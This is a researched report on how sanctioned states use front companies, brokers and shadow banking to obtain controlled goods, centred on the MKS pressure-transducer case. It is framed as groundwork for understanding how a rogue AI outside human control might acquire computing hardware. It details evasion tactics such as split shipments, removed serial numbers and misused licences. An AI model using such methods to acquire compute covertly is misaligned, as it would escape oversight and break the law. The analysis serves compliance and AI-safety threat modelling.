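# Front-company procurement networks: how sanctioned states buy controlled goods, and what this suggests about a rogue AI buying chips

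## What are controlled goods, and what is a front company?

Front-company procurement means buying goods through a company that hides who the real customer is. Governments use it to get goods that other countries forbid their suppliers to sell them. A firm in a third country orders a machine tool, a pressure gauge or a batch of microchips under its own name, pays for it and sends it on. The buyers, brokers, companies, shippers and payers who obtain goods for a hidden customer make up a procurement network. Iran and North Korea have relied on such networks for decades, Russia has relied on them heavily since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Chinese buyers have used similar means to get restricted AI chips. These cases are also relevant to how a rogue AI might try to buy or rent computing hardware. A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends and is no longer under the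 control of any person or organisation.

### Sanctions, export controls and dual-use goods

Two kinds of law restrict such a buyer. A sanction is a ban on dealing with a person, a company or a whole country. An export control is a ban on sending a particular item abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

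When OFAC blocks a company, it freezes whatever property the company has within US jurisdiction, and Americans may not deal with the company, even in ordinary goods such as office chairs. A payment can be enough to break the ban. The US Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice, in their *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), give the example of Toll Holdings, an Australian freight company that paid $6.1 million to settle 2,958 apparent violations. Toll had sent or received money through the US financial system for shipments that involved North Korea, Iran or Syria.

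A controlled good is an item that suppliers may not sell to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, without a licence. According to BIS, whether a sale needs a licence depends on such facts as what the item is, which country it will end up in and who will receive it, so the same instrument can need a licence for one country but not for another. BIS can grant a licence, though for some buyers its default is to refuse.

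Most of what the networks want is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. (The US Export Administration Regulations, or EAR, also cover purely civilian items, as BIS notes in *“Dual Use” and Other Types of Items Subject to the EAR*.) Sanctioned states seek dual-use goods abroad because they cannot make them at home. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020), a study from a Washington institute that tracks nuclear programmes, points out that weapons programmes need hundreds if not thousands of highly specialised goods. A developing country often cannot make them reliably, and cannot afford to build whole industries to try.

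Dual-use goods also give a buyer cover, because they have many innocent customers. In October 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges over an attempt to smuggle a jig grinder, a high-precision computer-controlled grinding machine, from the United States to Russia. Many engineering firms could use such a machine, but the United States controls its export because it could also serve nuclear and defence programmes. The prosecutors alleged that a Latvian company posed as the purchaser and that the defendants misled US and Latvian officials about the destination. US authorities intercepted the machine in Latvia, and two defendants have pleaded guilty.

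### How far US law reaches

Many countries control only direct exports from their own territory. The United States also claims control over goods after they have left, a principle the three departments state as "the law follows the goods". A licence requirement therefore applies to a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and to a transfer between two parties inside one foreign country. If an exporter ships an item to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates and asks the distributor to forward it to Iran, US law treats this as a reexport to Iran, and both firms may be liable.

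Some foreign-made goods fall under the same rules. One test is the share of the product's value that comes from controlled US content. The threshold is usually 25%, but it is 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Under this test, a $100,000 machine built in Malaysia with $15,000 of controlled US parts is covered if it goes to Iran, but not if it goes to most other countries. A separate rule covers certain goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology, software or equipment, even if no American takes part in the sale. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to a $300 million penalty over allegations that it had broken that rule by shipping millions of drives to the Chinese firm Huawei. In November 2026, BIS (2026) extended its controls again, to remote use of advanced AI chips in third-country data centres.

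US law applies to foreign resellers of AI chips, but it is hard to enforce, partly because the chips pass through so many hands. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, sells some directly and others through server builders and a few large distributors, which in turn supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. To punish a foreign reseller, the US government must either impose a civil penalty from a distance or indict and extradite someone. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that it can trace goods through foreign companies' records without help from the governments concerned.

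That help is patchy. Albright and colleagues scored the trade controls of 200 countries and territories for 2019/2020 and found that about 120 had no general export controls. A reseller in one of those places can break US law without breaking any law at home.

### Shells, fronts and the other parties to an order

Hidden buyers work through companies partly because companies are cheap and quick to create. The Egmont Group, a network of national agencies that collect reports of suspicious payments, says limited companies are often used to hide owners because they are easy to form. In *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), the group and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, define three types of company. A shell company has no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees. A front company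 is a fully functioning business used to disguise illicit finance. A shelf company is registered and then left dormant for a long time, so whoever takes it over gets an old registration date.

People who deal with export controls tend to use "front company" to mean any company, whether a shell or a working firm, that poses as the real customer while buying for someone hidden.

An invented case shows the difference between a front company and a shell company. A missile workshop in an embargoed country wants forty vacuum gauges from an American maker, and two companies in a foreign port city are willing to help. Larkmere Trading was founded last month and has only a certificate, a mailbox and a bank account. Osprey Laboratory Supplies has sold scales and glassware to hospitals for eleven years and has six employees and a warehouse. Its owner agrees, for a commission, to add the gauges to the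 firm's regular order. Either company would be acting as a front if it ordered the gauges, but only Larkmere is a shell. If Larkmere's founder had used it only to own a flat, it would still be a shell but not a front.

Other parties may be involved in the order. A broker finds the seller and arranges the deal, often without owning the goods. A freight forwarder books the transport and handles the shipping papers. The end user is the person or organisation that finally uses the goods, and BIS's definition excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries. Here the end user is the workshop. The American maker may ask Osprey for an end-use statement, a signed declaration of who will use the gauges, where and for what, and Osprey's owner will falsely name a hospital.

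Transshipment is sending goods through one place on the way to another, as when the gauges pass through the port city. Traders do it every day, and it is legal unless it serves to hide a forbidden destination. Diversion is moving goods from the declared buyer or place to a forbidden one. Larkmere's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, though the registration papers may well name someone else.

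A 2021 settlement has most of these elements. Alfa Laval Middle East, a Dubai-based subsidiary of a foreign company, paid $415,695 over the export of storage-tank cleaning units from a US company. OFAC found that it had conspired with companies in Dubai and Iran to get the units to Iran, and that the export documents falsely listed a Dubai company as the end user. Investigators had a memo from an Iranian distributor that set out how to buy US goods and reexport them to Iran while hiding their destination.

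### What the seller has to ask

The maker of the forty gauges sees the order from Osprey but not the workshop. Much of its legal position depends on what it knows, and BIS defines knowledge broadly. A seller knows a fact if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS may infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregards what it knows or wilfully avoids learning the facts.

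Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller's duty depends on red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that an export may be headed for a forbidden use, user or destination. The best-known example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags include a customer offering cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, declining routine installation, or listing a freight forwarder as the final destination. If the information that reaches the seller contains no red flags, the seller has no general duty to check what the customer says and may repeat it in the export papers.

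Once a red flag appears, the seller must ask about it and weigh the answers. If the answers explain the oddity, the sale can go ahead. If not, the seller should drop the sale or put the facts before BIS, for example in a licence application. BIS also warns firms not to "self-blind", for instance by having sales staff ask customers not to mention the real destination. Such a policy does not protect the firm from liability and usually counts against it when penalties are decided. The law can also treat what one employee knows as the knowledge of the whole firm.

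Sellers have to react to these warning signs, so a good front company shows very few of them. The bakery's order looks suspicious because bakers do not need lasers, while Osprey's order looks normal because laboratory suppliers buy gauges. Larkmere would have a harder time, since BIS lists a customer with little or no business background as a red flag. A working firm is therefore the better disguise, though it costs more to build and somebody has to recruit its owner.

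### The Entity List and the problem of new names

Sellers also check names against the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign companies and bodies that may not receive specified US goods without a licence. BIS started it in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and later widened it to other activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote.

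BIS explained in a 2025 rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that a listing had covered the named company and its branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries. A listed firm could therefore avoid the restrictions by setting up a new company and ordering through it. BIS would have to notice the new company, gather the facts and publish another rule, and the owner could register a third company in the meantime. BIS acknowledged putting substantial effort into this. It has also listed certain addresses, such as those of corporate-services or logistics firms associated with heavy diversion, which makes a new company less useful if it uses one of them.

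The broader Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would automatically extend the restrictions on listed entities to any foreign company that one or more of them own by at least 50%, directly or indirectly. OFAC has long applied the same threshold to the companies it blocks. In an example from BIS, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%, so C falls under the restrictions because their combined share is 50%. If C owns half of Company D, then D falls under them too. Where the listed owners face different terms, the strictest apply.

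Sellers could then no longer rely on comparing a customer's name with a list, because the list would not contain every restricted company. An exporter that knew a customer had a listed shareholder would have to find out how large the stake was. If it could not, it would have to apply for a licence unless an exception applied. A significant minority stake would be a red flag. BIS can hold exporters liable for unauthorised exports even if they made them unknowingly.

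For now, sellers are back under the old standard. The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025, but BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from November 10. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES linked the extension to the US-China trade truce in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

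Even in force, the rule would solve only part of the problem. It would catch a subsidiary that a listed company owns openly, but the 50% test would not apply to Osprey, which belongs to its founder and has no listed shareholder. Larkmere might belong on paper to a hired stranger, and an exporter who looked up its shareholders would find only the stranger's name. BIS conceded that in some jurisdictions ownership is opaque and accurate data are hard to get. Two red flags that predate the rule and remain in force may work better against this kind of front. One arises when a new customer's senior managers overlap with those of a listed company, and the other when a new customer asks for an item that the supplier designed for a firm now on the list.

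### What the buyers are after

Iran seeks equipment and materials for its nuclear, missile and military programmes, including pressure transducers (precise pressure gauges) and high-strength carbon fibre. North Korea seeks goods for its nuclear weapons and missiles, and FATF (2025) ranks it as the most significant actor in the financing of such programmes. Russia mainly seeks the microchips and other electronics on the Common High Priority List, which covers the goods its weapons makers need most. BIS advises banks to check whether their customers are among the firms that have shipped those goods to Russia since 2023. The smuggling of AI chips to China is relevant alongside these three cases because the smuggled goods provide computing power, which a rogue AI would be trying to buy.

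## How does a hidden purchase work, from order to delivery?

A hidden purchase looks like an ordinary import order to almost everyone who handles it. The maker sells to a company it can legally supply, the carrier moves a parcel between two open ports, and the bank passes on a payment for goods. Each deals with one stage, where usually only one or two facts are false. The table follows the fictional order for forty vacuum gauges, which Osprey Laboratory Supplies buys for the missile workshop.

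| Stage | What outsiders hear | What is false | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing; the workshop writes only to people it trusts | Nothing yet | Messages with model numbers and quantities |
| Choice of broker | Possible sellers hear of an unnamed customer in a permitted country | The customer's country | Inquiries, quotations, refusals |
| Order | The maker hears that Osprey wants forty gauges | Whose order it is | Purchase order, contract, invoice |
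| End-use statement | The maker, and BIS if the sale needs a licence, hear that a hospital will use the gauges | The end user | Signed statement, licence application |
| First shipment | The forwarder, the carrier and US customs hear that the gauges are going to the port city | The final destination | Export filing, air waybill or bill of lading |
| Onward shipment | A second carrier and the port's customs office hear of laboratory parts | The goods, the recipient or both | Second waybill, tracking number |
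| Payment | The banks see Osprey paying a supplier | Whose money it is | Transfer records, account-opening papers |

In practice the stages overlap, and money often moves before the goods do. Court files are the best place to see how the stages fit together, because investigators seize private messages as well as shipping papers. One unusually detailed file covers American pressure gauges that reached Iran's uranium enrichment programme through China. David Albright and colleagues reconstructed the case from the prosecution's exhibits. Albright had testified as an expert for the prosecution, so the account relies on the government's side of the case, though much of it is in the smugglers' own words.

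### The request from Tehran

The gauges were pressure transducers, which turn gas pressure into an electrical signal. MKS Instruments of Andover, Massachusetts, makes some of the best. They stay accurate close to a vacuum and resist corrosion. An enrichment plant needs both properties because its centrifuges spin in a vacuum and process uranium hexafluoride, a highly corrosive gas. Fewer than ten firms in the world make such instruments, according to Ian Stewart of King's College London in *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (The Diplomat, 2016).

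The end user was Kalaye Electric, the company that built Iran's centrifuge plants and had been under UN sanctions since 2006. Kalaye contracted with Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran firm that made and imported vacuum equipment, rather than approach foreign sellers itself. Eyvaz often passed the work to Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili's trading company, Nicaro Engineering, and Jamili turned to Sihai Cheng, a trader in Shanghai.

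Cheng and Jamili had done business since 2005, at first in Chinese goods. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleged in *Chinese National Detained in United Kingdom for Illegally Exporting U.S. Manufactured Parts* (2014) that Cheng had sold Jamili thousands of Chinese-made parts with nuclear uses. These included valves, electronic switches and steel bellows, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*. Jamili told Cheng in a 2007 e-mail that the parts were for a "very big" and "secret" project.

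In February 2009, Eyvaz asked Jamili for 790 of the American transducers, saying it could no longer buy them directly in England because of a new restriction. A specialist could have inferred a lot from its list, which covered three pressure ranges and described a highly corrosive gas that produced hydrofluoric acid, as uranium hexafluoride does when it meets moisture. The list also gave the same MKS model number for all three ranges, a mistake that MKS's agent in Shanghai later corrected. By that time, European suppliers and governments were investigating much smaller inquiries.

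MKS's headquarters never saw the list, although company procedure required the Shanghai office to send such an inquiry there.

### The broker and the order

Cheng first approached MKS's Shanghai office. He said his customer was in Singapore but refused to identify it, calling the name a commercial secret. The staff would not deal with him or tell him who their local agent was. Through a friend at an electronics factory in Ningbo, he learned that the agent was Wang Ping and arranged to meet him in person.

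Wang also asked who the real end user was. He insisted that the goods must not go to the Middle East, and Cheng promised that they really were for Singapore. When Wang asked whether the customer might resell them, Cheng said he did not know. Wang still worried that MKS could trace each transducer's serial number to its agent, and that payments between the two men's companies would be evidence. He agreed anyway in the hope of a large order, and Cheng told Jamili they were lucky to have met someone who "LOVES MONEY TOO MUCH".

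All this comes from an e-mail that Cheng sent to Jamili on 14 May 2009. The account is first-hand but not neutral, since Cheng was haggling over price and had reason to play up his difficulties. Stewart instead says that MKS's own staff referred Cheng to Wang. In both versions, the Shanghai office had heard from a buyer who would not name his customer, which is the kind of red flag that obliges a seller to ask questions. The staff did ask, but some of them were already selling transducers to unauthorised customers on the side, so the warning went no further.

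Cheng negotiated the price down from $1,850 to slightly under $1,800 per transducer, when legitimate buyers were paying roughly $1,000 to $1,200. He claimed to be making only 2% and said his supplier made 5%. The 5% figure is hard to believe, because the Shanghai group marked up its illegal sales by an average of 40%.

### Licences in other firms' names

MKS could not send these transducers to China without a licence from the Commerce Department, and could not send them to Iran at all. Qiang Hu, the sales manager of MKS Shanghai, was already getting round the licence requirement before Cheng appeared. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012) describes two methods that Hu and his colleagues used from 2007.

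Hu's group got transducers to Wang Ping in two ways. The first was to misuse the licences of real customers. MKS would usually obtain a licence to send a customer a fixed quantity, sometimes 200 or more, over about two years. The group ordered extra transducers, recorded them as sales to that customer and handed them to Wang. The second was to present a front company as a customer. Wang owned two, one in Shanghai and one in Hong Kong. The group told MKS's Andover office that the Shanghai company, Racy System Integration, would use the transducers to make medical plasma cleaning systems, and the office applied for a licence on that basis.

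The licences were genuine. The Commerce Department issued them on the application of a reputable American manufacturer, which described the goods truthfully and, in good faith, named the wrong user. When auditors came from Andover, the Shanghai office showed them a false set of books in which every transducer had gone to an authorised customer. The office also kept an accurate set listing the real buyers, prices and delivery addresses. MKS cooperated with prosecutors, who did not treat it as a target.

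Albright and colleagues point to one of the few signs of the scheme available to US officials, an unusual rise in the number of transducers going to Shanghai, but concede that it could also have meant that the office was selling well. Stewart adds that US officials had apparently let MKS Shanghai hold some of the goods in stock, probably because of the company's good record. Nobody outside the scheme seems to have compared the paperwork with the deliveries. Asking one of the real customers how many transducers had arrived might have exposed the surplus, and a visit to Racy System might have shown whether it made any medical equipment.

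Hu's group relied on corrupt employees inside the seller, which most front companies don't have. *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran* (Stewart, Stricker and Albright, 2014) describes it as possibly one of the more damaging insider cases of recent times. Without an insider, the broker has to lie to the seller directly. In 2006 an Iranian buyer sought aerial cameras that could be fitted to an F-4 fighter, and allegedly told a Dutch aviation firm to describe the user as a "geographical university". The firm's director and his son later pleaded guilty to conspiracy in the United States.

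### From Andover to Tehran

MKS shipped the transducers from Andover to its Shanghai office. Cheng inspected them in the Shanghai free trade zone and removed their serial numbers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*. The transducers then went to Hong Kong, and Cheng sent them by courier to Eyvaz or Jamili in Tehran. The first thirty left the United States around 24 April 2009 and left Hong Kong on 30 April. Later batches that year took up to about five weeks.

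The Iranians had asked for the order to be split into lots so that neither MKS nor Western governments would notice its size. Four shipments in 2009 carried 185 transducers in seven cartons. After a gap of several months, seven more shipments carried another 1,000 between the spring of 2010 and early 2011.

Removing the serial numbers led the end user to doubt that the transducers were American, as Jamili reported in April 2011. Cheng replied that he had seen the original cartons, and he had been sending photographs to prove it. One showed boxes from MKS headquarters addressed to an employee of the Shanghai office. The photographs and the courier's tracking numbers later became government exhibits that documented the route from Andover to Tehran.

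The carriers had much less information. Albright and colleagues note that a transport company often has no legal authority to open a sealed package, and that customs offices face far more cargo than they can inspect. They rely on tips and on papers such as the air waybill (the receipt for air cargo), the commercial invoice and the export filing. The filing for the transducers would have given no one in Andover reason for suspicion, because MKS was sending licensed goods to its own subsidiary. The papers differed most from the facts in Hong Kong, where American instruments with no serial numbers were leaving for Tehran.

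In other cases the smugglers misdescribed the goods on the export papers. Two naturalised US citizens who bought aircraft parts for Iran in 2006 and 2007 declared one shipment as commercial parts worth $900. Prosecutors said the parts were military and worth more than $4,000. Both men pleaded guilty.

Albright and colleagues estimate that each cascade, a linked group of centrifuges, needed about 20 transducers. Iran had installed 58 cascades in its two main plants by early 2012, which would have needed about 1,160 transducers, almost exactly the number Cheng had sent. The estimate is based on photographs of a pilot plant and drawings of the Pakistani design that Iran had copied, and it leaves out spares and breakages. If each cascade needed fewer transducers, Cheng's shipments met a larger share of Iran's needs.

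Cheng had hoped to sell 3,000. In June 2011 Jamili told him that the warehouse had enough for the next six months and that management had approved no new purchases. They never got another order, and Hu's arrest the next year ended their supply.

### Arrests and sentences

US agents arrested Hu in May 2012 while he was in Massachusetts on business. He pleaded guilty in October 2013, and in July 2014 the court sentenced him to 34 months in prison. BIS's *Order Denying Export Privileges* then barred him from taking any part in US exports until July 2024. The Wisconsin Project puts his illegal sales at more than $6.5 million. Iran paid Cheng over $1.8 million for the transducers, so Hu probably made most of his sales to other buyers, whose names are not public.

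British police arrested Cheng on 7 February 2014, when he came to England for a football match, and Britain extradited him that December. A year later he pleaded guilty to two counts of conspiracy and four of illegal export. He admitted exporting the 185 transducers from 2009, but his sentence was based on all 1,185. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*, Judge Patti Saris found he had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon" and sentenced him to nine years in January 2016.

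The two men sentenced were the ones who could be caught outside China and Iran. The United States has arrested nobody from Eyvaz. Iran refused to hand over Jamili, and US prosecutors dropped the charges against Jamili in a prisoner exchange eleven days before Cheng's sentencing. Cheng appealed, and his lawyer argued that Cheng would not have accepted the plea agreement if he had known that Jamili's charges would be dropped.

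The evidence against Cheng included tens of thousands of e-mails and chat messages, some from the computer he was carrying when the police arrested him. His chats with Jamili alone ran to more than 60,000 lines. In 2010 the two began using code words for the transducers, first "caterpillar parts" and then "electronic current indicator", but they discussed the change in the same chat log.

### Following the money

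The transducers went from Massachusetts to Tehran, and payment went back through a longer chain of intermediaries. The centrifuge programme paid Eyvaz, Eyvaz paid Jamili, and Jamili allegedly used bank accounts in the United Arab Emirates and Turkey to send money to Cheng's bank in China. Cheng then paid the group in Shanghai. He required a 30% deposit and the remaining 70% before shipment. He regularly complained about late payment, which happened partly because it was hard to get money out of Iran and partly because the Iranian side kept disputing prices it had already agreed.

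Cheng also told Jamili how he had dealt with Wang's fear of leaving a payment record. His contract was with Wang's company, but the money would go to a different company that belonged to one of Wang's relatives. Someone would need both the contract and the transfer to see the mismatch, and a bank normally has only the transfer.

Many such payments are in dollars, and a dollar payment between two foreign companies usually passes through the United States. Suppose a trading company in Dubai owes a distributor in Shanghai $80,000. The Dubai company's bank takes the money from the company's account and must then get dollars to the Shanghai bank. Foreign banks mostly do this by moving balances in accounts they hold at American banks, called correspondent accounts. If both banks have accounts at the same bank in New York, that bank moves $80,000 from one to the other. If they use different American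 banks, those two settle with each other over a US payment system. The Shanghai bank then credits the distributor.

US sanctions apply to a payment that passes through an American bank, even if neither company has an office or a customer in the United States. This is why the Australian freight company Toll owed OFAC a settlement.

The New York bank sees the names, addresses and account numbers of the two companies, the banks they use, the date, the amount and perhaps an invoice number. It can check the names against OFAC's list. It does not see the goods, the contract or the people behind either company, because neither company is its customer. The Dubai bank opened the account, so it should also have the registration papers, the declared owner's name and the history of payments in and out. But if the declared owner is a stand-in, its file is wrong about who owns the company.

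Much therefore depends on banks and regulators outside the United States. FATF's June 2025 study *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* examines how weapons programmes get round financial restrictions. Governments' submissions pointed to four main methods: using intermediaries, hiding beneficial owners, moving money in virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, and exploiting shipping. According to a summary by FSRC, the financial regulator of St Kitts and Nevis, intermediaries use third-country accounts and send payments through several banks in several countries, taking advantage of the differences between their rules.

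Only 16% of the countries that FATF and its regional partners have assessed were highly or substantially effective at applying the UN's financial sanctions on weapons proliferation. This is a fairly narrow test, since those sanctions apply to people and companies the UN has named. FATF also gives banks warning signs, such as a customer whose IP address does not match its stated location. The bank that holds the account is best placed to notice this mismatch.

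### What American banks saw of Iran's money

An American bank can learn very little from a single payment, but thousands of payments from many banks can reveal a network. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects reports of suspicious activity from American financial institutions. For FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025), its analysts searched these reports and data on correspondent accounts for payments in 2024 with a link to Iran. They kept only transfers of $500,000 or more whose link to Iran they could corroborate. That left 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion, all through correspondent accounts in the United States.

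FinCEN uses "shadow banking" to mean the front companies, banks and money exchangers through which Iran moves money despite sanctions. Exchange houses in Iran run companies abroad, mainly in the Emirates and Hong Kong, that make and receive payments for sanctioned Iranians. The sums by type of company were as follows.

| Type of company | Money sent or received in 2024 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
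| Likely shell companies | about $5 billion | 56% |
| Oil companies with links to Iran | about $4 billion | 44% |
| Shipping companies | about $707 million | 8% |
| Investment companies | about $665 million | 7% |
| Possible procurement companies | about $413 million | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a payment from a shell company to an oil company counts under both.

Most of the money came from oil. Buyers paid oil companies in the Emirates or shell companies in Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong companies sent billions on to other shells in Dubai. The Hong Kong companies also sent about $361 million to possible procurement companies, which paid almost nobody but electronics and technology firms. In the first three months of 2024, for example, two likely shells in Hong Kong sent around $30 million to a company in Oman. That company's suppliers might have seen only a customer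 in Oman, since little besides the payments from Hong Kong would have connected it to Iran.

Some of the signs that FinCEN used appear in the payment itself. For example, Hong Kong companies sent or received 81% of their money through accounts at banks in mainland China, so the company's address and its bank's address did not match. Such mismatches are common in honest trade too. To find other signs, someone has to look up whether the company is newly registered, has any online presence, or shares an address with a company that OFAC has already sanctioned. Just 166 companies with links to Iran accounted for 95% of the activity, which suggests that finding a fairly small number of companies could expose most of these payments. But the analysts studied the 2024 payments in 2025, after the money had moved.

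The $9 billion covers only activity that banks found suspicious, and it can include attempted payments, lawful business and the same activity counted more than once. FinCEN therefore calls the companies "likely" shells and "potential" procurement firms. The $500,000 threshold is the most important limitation for studying procurement, because it would probably have excluded most of Cheng's payments. He received a little over $1.8 million for eleven shipments, an average of about $165,000 each, and took it in instalments.

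## How has Iran kept its networks going for decades?

Sihai Cheng's pressure transducers went into centrifuges whose design came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge drawings from the Netherlands in the 1970s to build his country's enrichment plants. In 1987, Khan's associates met Iranian officials in Dubai and sold them drawings and sample parts. In the mid-1990s, they sold Iran components for about 500 centrifuges.

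Dubai suited this trade because it re-exported all kinds of goods, so an order from a trading house there looked normal to a European workshop. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, one of Khan's associates, ran a Dubai computer firm that served as a front. The network collapsed after German and Italian authorities stopped the ship *BBC China* in October 2003 with centrifuge parts for Libya on board. Khan confessed on Pakistani television four months later.

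Iran thus lost a supplier that had offered designs, parts and advice. By then it could build centrifuges itself, and it turned to ordinary traders for the parts it could not make.

### From centrifuges to drones

Missile and drone makers were buying through similar channels while the transducers were still being shipped to Tehran. They mostly wanted electronics, which are easier to get than transducers because distributors in many countries stock American connectors and circuits. An Iranian buyer can often order them from a Chinese reseller without contacting an American company.

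Iranian buyers also added new hubs while continuing to use Dubai. By 2010 they were using companies in mainland China and Hong Kong, and recent cases also involve Turkey, Armenia and Ukraine. Most of these recent cases still involve the Emirates. The U.S. Justice Department alleges that one Tehran chief executive sent computer processors and railway signalling equipment to Iran through two companies there until July 2025. In another case, it alleges that buyers told American distributors the goods would stay in the Emirates or Armenia.

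Iran's networks have sought computers for some time. Iran Watch's *Two Iranian Men Charged by Federal Grand Jury* (2020) covers an indictment over export-controlled servers.

### Thirteen years, four company names

Baoxia Liu's is the clearest example of a long-lasting network. US prosecutors allege that Liu and three associates bought American parts from May 2007 until at least July 2020 for customers with ties to Iran's defence ministry and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the armed forces with its own missiles and drones. Victoria Cheng's *Case Study on smuggling sensitive U.S.-origin items through Chinese front companies* (2024), written for David Albright's institute, describes the scheme, largely from the indictment.

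Liu's group approached sellers in the name of four companies, which prosecutors say it used interchangeably. Abascience Tech advertised electronic components, Sunway Tech advertised communication equipment, and Raybeam Optronics advertised infrared imaging. The fourth, Sunray Global Technology, was registered in Hong Kong. If a seller grew suspicious of one name, the group could use another.

The companies were more closely linked than they looked. Sunray and Raybeam shared an Iranian director, who also chaired Rayan Roshd Afzar, one of the Iranian customers, which made drone components. A seller who looked up Sunray's directors might have found him. BIS tells sellers to look for red flags such as overlapping managers, but a seller has to check two companies to see the overlap.

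Much of what the group bought would not have raised suspicion. Its orders from 15 American companies included resistors, toggle switches, dowel pins and military-standard fasteners. The multi-filament winder was more revealing, because such machines can wind fibre into rocket motor cases. The group also bought digital compasses and integrated circuits. Another customer, Shiraz Electronics Industries, belonged to the defence ministry and made radar and other military electronics.

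According to the prosecutors, the group hid the Iranian customers from the sellers and falsified the export filings. Victoria Cheng notes that the filing system relies on exporters to be honest, and that they often list a shipping or trading company as the end user. She suggests that the government reject such entries when they are filed, perhaps using AI. That would catch a careless front company, but not one that names a plausible factory.

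OFAC sanctioned Abascience and Rayan Roshd Afzar in 2017. The buying continued for three more years, according to the dates prosecutors gave. Victoria Cheng searched trade databases for the four companies and found nothing. She writes that the databases may not cover all the years, or that sanctioned companies may disappear and trade under other names.

All four defendants were still fugitives in August 2024. When the U.S. Justice Department announced the charges that January, a Commerce Department official said that proliferators "cannot hide behind front companies in third countries".

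### The cases of 2025 and 2026

US agencies have since made several more networks public, though the legal standing of these cases varies a good deal. OFAC can sanction someone on its own findings, without a trial, and a criminal complaint contains only allegations. Of the five cases in the table, only Reza Dindar's has ended in a conviction.

| Buyer | Years of activity | Route | Goods | Legal position |
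|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reza Dindar | 2010–2014 | United States, China, Iran | Sonar parts | Guilty plea, June 2026 |
| Jamshid Ghomi | 2011–2023 | United States, Emirates, Iran | Networking and encryption equipment | Arrest on a complaint, June 2026 |
| Rah Roshd | From 2020 | Mainly Chinese suppliers, with payment from the Emirates | Drone and missile parts | Complaint, April 2025 |
| Bahram Tabibi | Not stated | Ukraine, Iran | Aircraft instruments | Sanctions, November 2025 |
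| Ali Majd Sepehr | Not stated | United States, Dubai, Iran | Network security equipment | Sanctions, May 2026 |

In the U.S. Justice Department's *Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Arrest Warrants*, an FBI agent alleges that Rah Roshd, an Iranian company, bought American parts while rarely needing to deal with Americans. Its commercial manager, Reza Amidi, had held the same job at Qods Aviation Industries, a state drone maker, and OFAC sanctioned him in December 2013. Between 2020 and 2024, he was sending parts lists to Rah Roshd's chief executive, Hossein Akbari, and Qods had become a customer.

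Akbari asked suppliers in China, the Emirates and Germany for prices. He called himself "Danial White" or "Danial Yousef", and sometimes wrote from an e-mail address that misspelled the name of a real company in the Emirates. Some suppliers knew he was in Iran. In May 2020 a Chinese seller of telescopic masts replied that it could not take payment from Iran or ship there, and suggested he pay from another country, such as the Emirates. Akbari said all his shipments went through Dubai, and the seller eventually agreed.

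Another Chinese supplier balked when Amidi asked it to send a refund to a man who had not made the payment. Amidi answered that Iranian merchants usually paid through exchange brokers and did not know whose account the money came from. He was describing, from the customer's side, the shadow banking that FinCEN traced through American correspondent accounts.

Three shell companies in the Emirates allegedly paid a Chinese factory for electric motors of a type used in anti-lock brakes. The payments were in dollars and passed through two American banks. Rah Roshd sold 25,000 of the motors to a missile maker for $240,000, less than $10 each.

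In September 2022, Ukrainian forces shot down an Iranian Mohajer-6 drone that Russia was flying. It contained a signal limiter from a Brooklyn company whose parts Akbari sought prices for, and a servo motor of the same make and model as one on an invoice to Amidi. The types of part match, but the evidence does not trace a sale. Akbari asked about that type of limiter in April 2023, seven months after the drone was shot down. Akbari and Amidi were both still at large when the U.S. Justice Department announced the charges in *Iranian Company and Two Iranian Nationals Charged*.

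Iran has also used front companies in Ukraine while its drones were attacking the country. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Disrupts Iran's Transnational Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* (2025) names Bahram Tabibi, an agent in Iran who ran two of these companies, GK Imperativ Ukraina and Ekofera. They supplied Iran's state aircraft manufacturer with magnetometers and attitude indicators, which show an aircraft's tilt. A colleague in Iran handled the payments and some of the shipments.

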